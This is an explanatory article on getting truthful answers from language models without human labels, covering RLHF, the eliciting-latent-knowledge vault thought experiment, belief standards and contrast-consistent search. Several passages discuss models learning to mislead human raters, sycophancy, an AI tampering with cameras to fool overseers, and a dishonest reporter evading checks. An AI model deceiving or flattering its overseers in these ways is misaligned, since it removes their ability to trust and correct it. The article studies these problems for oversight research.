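# Eliciting what a language model believes without human labels

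## Who decides what counts as the right answer

Label-free elicitation is a group of methods for getting accurate answers from a language model without telling it, during training, which answers are right. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. People usually train one to answer questions well by writing sample answers, marking answers as true or false, or picking the better of two. These sample answers and judgments are called *labels*, and the person or group that supplies them is the *overseer*. Overseers make mistakes, and researchers expect future models to work on problems that no available person can check, so some researchers have looked for ways to do without labels.

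*Elicitation* means getting a model to use an ability or concept it already has, rather than teaching it a new one. Researchers assume that a model trained on a large share of the world's text already represents a good deal about what is true, whether or not its output states it, and they call this information *latent knowledge*. The two leading methods are contrast-consistent search (2022), which trains a small classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, and internal coherence maximization (2025), which looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. Both use a consistency test in place of the overseer's verdict used in ordinary training.

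### How a base model becomes an assistant

The first and largest stage of training produces a *base model*, a network adjusted to predict the next word of a text as well as it can. Predicting text is different from answering questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a base model made by OpenAI. When asked for a short story in French about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. This was a sensible prediction, because one writing exercise often follows another on a web page.

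Their remedy, InstructGPT, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the most popular way of turning base models into assistants. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a *reward model*, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a score. If answers A and B get the scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model's estimate of the chance that a contractor prefers A is

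P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of two points raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' actual choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the assistant answers about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model, not a person, scores each answer. Training then pushes the assistant towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the version that imitates the sample answers.

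The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and on tasks like summarization InstructGPT made up information about half as often (21% against 41%). Human labels are a useful signal, and any method that drops them has to make up for losing it.

Still, nothing in the procedure refers to the truth. The reward model learns which answer a contractor picked, and the assistant learns what the reward model scores highly, so "correct" comes to mean "what the overseer marked correct". Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of people, who were following instructions that the researchers wrote. These contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. The instructions also affected the model's answers. When asked what happens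 if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody can accurately predict it. The researchers suspect this happened because they told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked beyond human supervision because a model that imitates people may reproduce their errors, and a model that learns to produce text people rate highly may produce errors that raters cannot detect.

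### Misconceptions learned from human text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief or superstition. One is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, a false claim that people often repeat. The paper calls this an *imitative falsehood*, meaning a false answer that the training text makes likely.

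More training of the same kind does not correct such an error and may make it worse. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of four sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The largest models were generally the least truthful in their families. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

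The 58% figure makes GPT-3 look wrong more often than it was in ordinary use, because the researchers had thrown out questions that it consistently got right. That filtering is a weaker explanation for why larger models did worse, since the same trend appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that wasn't used to choose the questions. And when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. This is good evidence that the larger models failed on the original questions because they had learned more thoroughly what people say. The scores are from 2021 and are out of date; InstructGPT already gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But training still rewards any base model for reproducing people's common mistakes, because those mistakes are part of the text it learns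 to predict.

### Errors that raters miss

Ratings can correct a misconception if the rater notices it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures what happens when raters don't. It distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. RLHF directly raises only the reward model's score, in the hope that correctness and human approval will rise with it.

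In the main experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second experiment, the model wrote programs, and ten students each had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After RLHF, the evaluators approved the model's output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but its correctness barely changed. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the question-answering set-ups, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The model's invented quotations and statistics had become more convincing, and its faulty programs now passed the few tests that the students wrote.

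This result needs a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering experiment had cut the stories to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the average story had about 5,000. They had another model, GPT-4o, compare the full and shortened versions, and concluded that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model never received the story. Under those conditions, the assistant could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not reward correct answers, so the assistant could only learn to write persuasively.

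Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the question-answering set-ups with the full stories, a newer model that could fit them in its context window, and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas there had been no gain in the original study. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two set-ups, although they also found milder truncation in the programming data. The original researchers replied that the restrictions were deliberate, since real raters often cannot check a long document in the time they have.

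Even with that reply, the experiment doesn't support the 2024 paper's claim that RLHF misleads people under ordinary conditions. It does support a narrower claim, that training rewards answers that sound right when neither the rater nor the reward model can check them. People fear this situation will arise with tasks beyond human ability, so the experiment is still relevant, though more as a picture of a possible future than as a measurement of present practice.

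*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. In a set of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The raters in these cases may have known what they were approving, so this fault differs somewhat from an error they fail to notice, but both reach the model through human feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which such preferences bias the reward model and then shift the model's behaviour. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question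 how strong it is when the feedback comes from paid annotators rather than users.

### Gold labels, prompts and probes

Researchers need labels to score even a method that uses none, and it matters which ones they use. A *gold label* is a benchmark's own reference answer, treated as correct. A *human label* is an answer from an annotator, who may be wrong. Gold labels usually come from people too, but are produced with more care. For the story questions above, three to five people without a time limit settled the gold answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced internal coherence maximization, uses a collection of paired assistant responses called Alpaca, where the gold label is the majority vote of four people and the human label is one annotator's opinion. For the paper's mathematics benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the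 intermediate steps, so those gold labels come partly from a model.

Gold labels contain errors too. An outside checker disagreed with 7 out of 100 reference answers in TruthfulQA, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the mistakes were the checker's. A method that scores 95% on a benchmark has agreed with a careful panel 95% of the time. That is close to being right 95% of the time on arithmetic, but much less close on a question like which reply is more helpful. The *supervised ceiling* is the score that the same model reaches when researchers train or prompt it with gold labels. The gap between a label-free method's score and this ceiling shows how much the method could improve. A method can easily beat training on human labels and still fall short of the ceiling.

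The simplest way to get an answer from a model is to ask. A *zero-shot* prompt contains the question and no worked examples. A *few-shot* prompt includes some examples, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its internal settings, or *weights*. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on examples. Base models often do badly zero-shot. On the three main benchmarks in the 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, they were often no better than guessing, even with a carefully tuned prompt, but did far better with gold-labelled examples. The examples may only show the model which of its existing concepts to apply, or they may teach it something new. Both are probably true to some degree, and the case for elicitation depends on the first explanation accounting for most of the improvement.

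A more direct approach bypasses the output. As a model processes a text it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, and these are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through the same function σ as above, which turns it into a probability:

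p(true) = σ(θ · a + b).

A probe takes the model's activations a as input, and training sets only the probe's weights θ and constant b. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they could not compare InstructGPT's statements with its beliefs because the model was a black box. Probes are an attempt to see a little of what happens inside the model.

Burns and colleagues trained probes on models' activations, using gold labels from ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 83.7% of the time, while the same models' zero-shot answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. So the activations carry information that the answers leave out, though some of the gap may come from what the probes learned from the labels. Probes can also fail badly on errors unlike those they were built to catch. Wen and colleagues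 tested a probing method that had rated faulty programs from a deliberately sabotaged model as more suspect than sound ones 99.3% of the time. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing.

### Keeping some labels, or none

Two other lines of research address unreliable overseers by making better use of human labels. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a weaker supervisor (a person or a smaller model) labels the data, and a stronger model trains on those labels, mistakes included. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn the task the supervisor intended and outperform the supervisor, without copying the mistakes.

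*Easy-to-hard generalization* trains the model only on questions that people can answer reliably. The hope is that the skill carries over to hard questions, for which nobody has trustworthy labels.

The 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues treats label-free elicitation as the extreme case of weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers ignore the weak supervisor altogether. This removes the supervisor's errors, but also the main way the overseer told the model what to aim at. The loss hardly matters for a sum, because the overseer and the model presumably have the same idea of a correct sum. It may matter a great deal for a quality like helpfulness, since even InstructGPT's contractors, working from shared instructions, disagreed on about a quarter of their comparisons. An overseer without labels still chooses the questions and words the task. Wen and colleagues would also have people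 write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended. That is much less guidance than tens of thousands of rankings, and it leaves open the central question about these methods, which is whether training a model on its own labels still aims it at what the overseer wants.

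## What it means for a model to believe something it does not say

Training a model on its own labels assumes that it has answers of its own, which can mean several things. For example, when asked whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, GPT-3 replied that it may. To say what the model believed when it gave that reply, we have to distinguish five things.

The *output* is the text the model produces. It depends on the wording of the question and on the text before it, so a model might answer yes to a question after a list of folk remedies and no to the same question after a page of medical exam questions.

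What the model *could work out* is the answer it would reach if something led it to combine what it has learned. For example, its training text might include surveys that found arthritis is no more common among people who crack their knuckles than among people who don't. It follows that knuckle cracking doesn't cause arthritis, but the model may never have drawn that conclusion.

What a model represents as true depends on its activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an internal representation of truth as a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, where the model uses the tag, along with other information, to determine its output. This section uses *belief* in that sense. *Latent knowledge* is a looser term, since the model need not use the information in this way. If GPT-3 tagged the arthritis claim as false but answered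 yes, it believed the claim was false and did not say so.

A *simulated belief* is the model's representation of what some person or character believes. For example, a model can better continue a letter from a grandmother who scolds children for cracking their knuckles if it represents her belief that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. A model can represent many people's opinions on the same question, and these opinions can contradict one another and the model's own tag.

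The true answer is no, whatever any model represents. A model that learned from bad sources could represent the arthritis claim as true, and even a perfect reading of its beliefs would then give the overseer a wrong answer.

### A vault, a camera and two reporters

A model's prediction of what its overseer believes is easily mistaken for the model's own belief. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this confusion with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery that the owners cannot operate themselves. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the diamond seems safe. Another model learns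 to predict these judgments, and the system searches for the actions with the best predicted judgments.

The search may select actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, because the footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal and nobody watching would object. But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account somewhere, or it could not have predicted the footage after the camera stopped showing the room. The overseers need a way to get that information out. This poses no philosophical puzzle about minds, since everyone understands what it means for a camera not to show what is really there.

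The overseers' obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any attempt at tampering is plain to see, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization.

To show how the remedy could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depends on which. Given the values of some variables, one can compute probabilities for the rest. The two nets use different variables. The predictor might have one for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or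 "in a robber's pack".

One possible reporter is the *direct translator*, which finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and reports which of the person's options that location falls under. This is the answer the person should believe. Another is the *human simulator*, which applies the person's own reasoning to only the footage and the actions, and reports what the person would conclude. If someone has taken the diamond and skilfully tampered with the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

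Training with labels compares the two only through their answers. It adds up a penalty ℓ for each mismatch between the reporter's answer R(x) and the person's label y(x):

L(R) = Σ ℓ(R(x), y(x)), summed over the training cases x.

In every case that people can check, the translator T and the simulator H both match the label, so T(x) = H(x) = y(x) and L(T) = L(H), whatever penalty the researchers choose. But suppose the footage fooled the labellers in ten of 1,000 cases. The simulator would still match every label, including the ten wrong ones, while the translator would be penalised for answering those ten correctly. Training would therefore favour the simulator.

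More labels from the same people don't help, because whenever the two reporters disagree and the translator is right, the label is wrong. Researchers could stage some tampering themselves and label it correctly. That would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the researchers.

Another option is to choose between reporters on something other than how well they match the labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on proposed solutions to the problem, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes inside the predictor. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one of the possible worlds that fit what the human can see. Its answers would vary as required without revealing the tampering.

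None of this shows that real training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they think it plausible that translation is the most natural way for a network to answer. They reject a strategy if it fails in any scenario they can coherently describe, however unlikely. Burns and colleagues instead study the problem empirically, using existing models. But the thought experiment shows, for their work too, that a high score on questions people can check is no evidence about which kind of reporter one has.

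### Whether the model is judging the statement at all

The vault's predictor has to account for the tampering to predict accurately, but a language model may not need to work out whether a sentence it reads is true. Burns and colleagues therefore say that a method like theirs works only if the model can evaluate whether the input is true and is actually doing so.

A model that cannot add does not represent whether "22 + 59 = 237" is true, so a probe cannot find the answer in its activations. A model that would answer the knuckle question correctly in an exam may also not evaluate the same claim in a novel, where the next word depends mostly on the plot. Burns and colleagues write that it isn't clear exactly when their conditions hold. Where gold labels exist, a supervised probe gives a partial check. If it separates true statements from false ones well, the activations contain the difference.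 If it fails, the model may be unable to tell them apart, it may be able to but not do so on these inputs, or it may store the answer in a form that the probe cannot read.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) suggests an experiment that bears on this, though it is unlikely to settle the matter. The researcher tells the model to think hard about the next sentence, shows it the sentence, and then probes its activations. If the probe did better than without the instruction, that would suggest the model had been able to judge whether the sentence was true all along but had not been doing so.

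### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

Some researchers think language models have no beliefs to find. Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) called the models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together word sequences according to how often they combine, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan (2022) allowed that a model may store knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but he noted that nobody means it literally when they say that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is. He argued that a bare language model only computes which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

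The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with the means it uses. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about how firms will perform. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things. Similarly, a model trained only to predict the next word may predict better by tracking which statements are true.

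I think this reply succeeds against the claim that models *cannot* have beliefs, and it does no more than that.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that whether a given model has beliefs is largely an empirical question, since accurate beliefs bring a creature little advantage in some environments and having beliefs at all is a disadvantage in others. Their reply also gives equal support to the view that a model simulates beliefs and the view that it has them, because a model that predicts internet text gains from tracking both what is true about knuckles and what grandmothers think about them.

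In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein answer related challenges, including the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

### Four standards for a belief

If the question is empirical, it needs a test. With people, economists can use money. Suppose someone announces a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. If she really gives the claim probability p, her expected payment is

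p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

When a quadratic scoring rule pays a person for announcing a probability x, her expected payoff has slope 2(p − x), where p is her honest opinion, so she earns most by announcing x = p. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would want to. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model and propose four standards that a representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

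*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The evidence is a probe's score on settled facts. Accuracy matters because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if the true ones help explain its success. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs?* makes the related point that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs, so one has to measure against what a rational agent would believe. The weakness of accuracy as a standard is that most people accept settled facts and anyone can look them up, so a probe may be tracking what is widely accepted or easy to look up instead of what the model believes.

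*Coherence* requires the model's verdicts to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A researcher can test this without labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for even and odd should add up to 1. However, a well-informed person's opinions are coherent too, so a model can pass the test by simulating that person's beliefs.

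*Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the representation to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Early evidence was somewhat unfavourable. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction marking truth in the activations could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard and expect better tools to make it easier to meet.

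*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation in producing its output. Levinstein and Herrmann explain this requirement with the example of a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. The man's forecasts are accurate, but his uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares based on his own bad forecasts. A supervised probe can likewise extract accurate answers that the model doesn't rely on, because training rewards the probe only for accuracy.

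Evidence that a model uses a representation comes from intervening on it. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain, and a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was relying on that representation. The results are easiest to interpret when the model's task is to label statements true or false. They are harder to interpret in other tasks, because a deceptive model also benefits from accurate beliefs but its outputs will look quite different from an honest model's.

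The human simulator from the vault is a useful test of these standards. It is accurate wherever people can check, and about as coherent and uniform as a person is. Editing it may well change the output too, if the model's task is to predict what a person would say. Ruling it out therefore depends largely on the requirement that the model use the representation *in the way a belief is used*. One way to test this would be to vary the speaker. A representation of the grandmother's opinion should affect the letters the model writes for her but not those it writes for a doctor, whereas a belief should affect both. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that no comprehensive test for use exists yet, because nobody understands well enough how a model's parts combine to produce its output.

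Another reply objects to relying so heavily on the model's internals. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* starts from these four conditions, asks what features a representation must have to count as a belief, and argues, as its title indicates, that interpretability needs behavioural evidence. This objection has become stronger since 2024. Herrmann and Levinstein distrusted behavioural evidence partly because a model's behaviour was little more than text, but a model that carries out tasks with software tools gives an observer more behaviour to study.

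### A thinner notion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, largely sidestep the dispute. They use "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information encoded in a model's weights, and they care whether something in the weights causes consistently successful predictions. This standard is easy to meet, because if a model keeps answering new questions correctly without outside help, the cause must lie in its weights. Shanahan could accept the standard, since he grants that a model stores information.

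The looser standard has trouble with the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, though. That many people expect arthritis is also real-world information, and it also helps a model make successful predictions. Farquhar and colleagues might say that this is knowledge about people, while the medical fact is knowledge about joints. That is right, but to find out which feature concerns joints, a researcher has to look at how the model uses each one, and this brings back part of the stricter standard. Farquhar and colleagues need the distinction themselves, because their main worry about label-free methods is that such methods may pick up a simulated person's beliefs instead of the model's own knowledge. When one of their probes appeared to report a character's opinion, they noted that it might only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

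The notion of belief an overseer needs depends on the purpose. The thin one is enough for someone who only wants correct answers. Lie detection needs the stricter one, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so the researcher must establish the belief independently of the detector. Cooney (2026) did this in *Did you lie?* by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, then checking that each belief appeared in the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and carried over to tasks outside its training. According to a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, most earlier test models of this kind do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

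Cooney tested four detectors. When a prompt told a model to lie, all four did better on more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that read activations or answer probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. Part of that score comes from how the models were chosen, since a belief counted as verified only if it appeared in the written reasoning. A belief like the vault predictor's, which never appears in any text, would not have counted.

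## Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a model's answers in its activations rather than in the text it outputs. Given a model and a set of questions with two possible answers, CCS produces a probe that can answer more questions. Burns and colleagues released the method in December 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

Contrast-consistent search relies on the fact that the answer to a clear-cut yes-or-no question cannot be both yes and no. If some quantity inside a model tracks truth, it should be high for one of two opposite answers and low for the other. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to behave this way, so searching for this pattern might find the truth without anyone labeling answers as correct.

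### Contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* is two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, that combine the same question with two mutually exclusive answers. For example, x⁺ could be "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ "Are cats mammals? No". For a film review, the answers are "positive" and "negative", and for a news story, they are the right topic and a randomly chosen wrong one.

The model reads each text, and the researchers record its activations φ(x) at the last token, usually in the last layer.

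The two texts in a pair differ in their last word, and they also differ in that one is true and the other false. The last word causes trouble. A probe that only detected whether a text ended in "Yes" could give every x⁺ a probability of 1 and every x⁻ a probability of 0. Its verdicts would be perfectly opposite and perfectly confident, and it would answer yes to everything. To prevent this, the researchers average the activations of all the texts ending in "Yes" and subtract that average, μ⁺, from each of them. They do the same for the texts ending in "No":

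φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺, φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Suppose one activation is 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and −5 for texts ending in "No", and that it is 1 higher when the text is true and 1 lower when it is false. The activation is then 6 for true "Yes" texts and 4 for false ones, and −4 for true "No" texts and −6 for false ones. If "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, the two groups average 5 and −5. Subtracting each group's average removes the effect of the last word, leaving 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

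This works so neatly only because half of the answers are yes. If yes were right 90% of the time, the averages would be 5.8 and −5.8, and the values for the pair about cats would be 0.2 and −0.2, so a little noise could hide the difference. If yes were right every time, both values would be 0. Burns and colleagues used gold labels to balance their datasets so that each answer was right half of the time. Benchmarks come with these labels, but an overseer who has only unlabelled questions can't balance a dataset this way. Some important questions, such as whether a program contains a deliberate security hole, probably have the same answer nearly every time.

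The researchers also rescale the activations, though this matters less. Even on balanced data, subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference within the pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not reflect the model's knowledge.

### The two penalties

The probe has the same form as a supervised one, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b). The difference is in how the researchers choose the weights θ and the constant b. With no labels to match, they minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

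consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities of the two statements add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when the less likely statement has a probability of 0. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No", the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Other pairs of verdicts cost more or less:

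| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training uses both losses because a probe could minimize either one without distinguishing between the statements in a pair. Answering 0.5 to everything would reduce the consistency loss to zero, and calling every statement false would do the same for the confidence loss. Minimizing both together pushes the probe to call one statement in each pair true and the other false.

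This account of why the method needs both penalties is incomplete. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS does well and a confidence penalty slightly different from the original. With both penalties, average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% across the datasets. With the confidence penalty alone it ranged from 81% to 100%, and with the consistency penalty alone it fell to between 60% and 70%. Accuracy with the consistency penalty alone stayed about as low when they blocked the routes by which a probe can end up always answering 0.5, so such probes don't appear to explain the drop.

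Their explanation is that activations hardly vary in some directions. A probe that points in such a direction has learned nothing, but it gives every statement a probability close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 and the consistency loss is tiny. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and because of how researchers build contrast pairs, one of those directions often separates true from false. So the requirement that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, which gave the method its name, matters less than the original reasoning suggests.

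### Training the probe and reading its answers

Training starts from a random direction and adjusts θ and b step by step to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues ran this ten times from different starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. The starting point can greatly affect accuracy. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem got accuracies from 49% to 90% across 30 starting points. Keeping the lowest-loss run helps only if runs with lower loss tend to be more accurate.

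After training there are two estimates of the chance that the answer is yes. One is p(x⁺), and the other is 1 − p(x⁻). They may disagree a little, so the researchers average them:

p(yes) = ½ [p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)].

For the verdicts 0.9 and 0.2 this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and the answer is yes.

Averaging can give the right answer even when a probe's two probabilities are inconsistent. A probe that gave 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.7 to "No" would be rating both statements as probably true. Its loss would be 0.91, but the average of 0.95 and 1 − 0.7 would be 0.625, which still favours yes. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a forum post that re-ran the experiments, found similar inconsistencies in practice. The loss on questions outside the training set was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss from giving every statement a probability of 0.4. The probes had overfitted their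 training questions and often confidently rated both statements in a new pair as true, or both as false. They usually still chose the right answer, because they tended to give it a higher probability than the wrong one.

Collin Burns replied that he cares mainly about accuracy, and that because the method needs no labels, an overseer can always include the questions of interest in the training set. This reply is reasonable if the goal is only to get correct answers, but it defends the original idea less well, because a probe that gives contradictory answers on new questions has not found a quantity that obeys the logic of negation.

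### Which side is true

Suppose the probe had given 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? No". The loss would again be 0.05, because swapping the two values changes neither penalty, but the average would be 0.15 and the answer would be no. Training can therefore end with a probe whose high values mean "false", so CCS sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true.

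Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both readings and reported the better score. This requires gold labels, but only enough to make one yes-or-no choice per test set. It also means that a CCS probe, unlike zero-shot answers, can never score below 50%.

Choosing the better of the two readings adds little to the score of a probe that merely guesses. On 400 questions, about the size of most of the test sets, such a probe would average about 52%. But a probe pointing in a random direction often does better than guessing. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* scored untrained probes, and on some easy datasets they averaged about 75%. True and false statements probably differ in so many activations there that almost any direction picks up part of the difference, and choosing the better reading then gives it the right sign. Burns agreed that later work should use random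 probes as the baseline. He also pointed out that training raised accuracy from roughly 75% to 95% in the post's plots, which removes four-fifths of the errors, and he doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. The 2022 paper did not report random probes, so its scores don't show how much of the accuracy came from training.

An appendix to the 2022 paper proposes a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one group and "cats are reptiles" in the other. One of the two must be false, so "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must also be false, and the group the probe puts that sentence in is the false one. Joining the statements with "or" instead gives a sentence that must be true. This works only if the model represents whether combined sentences are true and a probe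 trained on single statements can detect it. Burns and colleagues described the idea as possible in principle and did not test it.

Labels are still an easy way to decide whether to flip a probe's scores. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting when a model makes things up, trains CCS with the original loss, then uses the benchmark's labelled training examples to make this choice. This is a small departure from label-free training, since one reliable label could in principle be enough for a good probe. But someone has to supply that label, and for a weak probe a single label would often lead to the wrong choice.

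### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models. GPT-J predicts the next word, like GPT-3. RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned mainly by filling in missing words. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. UnifiedQA had further training in answering questions, and T0 in following prompts for many tasks. The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one sentence follows from another, the likelier ending of a story, reading comprehension and common sense. Nine datasets provided 1,000 questions each, and one provided 500. The researchers trained without labels on 60% of the questions and tested on the rest, using about nine wordings per dataset.

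The main comparison was with zero-shot answers. Models often lean towards one of the two answers whatever the question, so the researchers moved the threshold until the model chose each answer half of the time. This *calibrated zero-shot* method raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. It benefits from the balanced datasets just as CCS does. The table gives the average accuracy over all datasets and wordings, in percent:

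| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its earlier training had included nine of the ten datasets, which inflates its zero-shot score.

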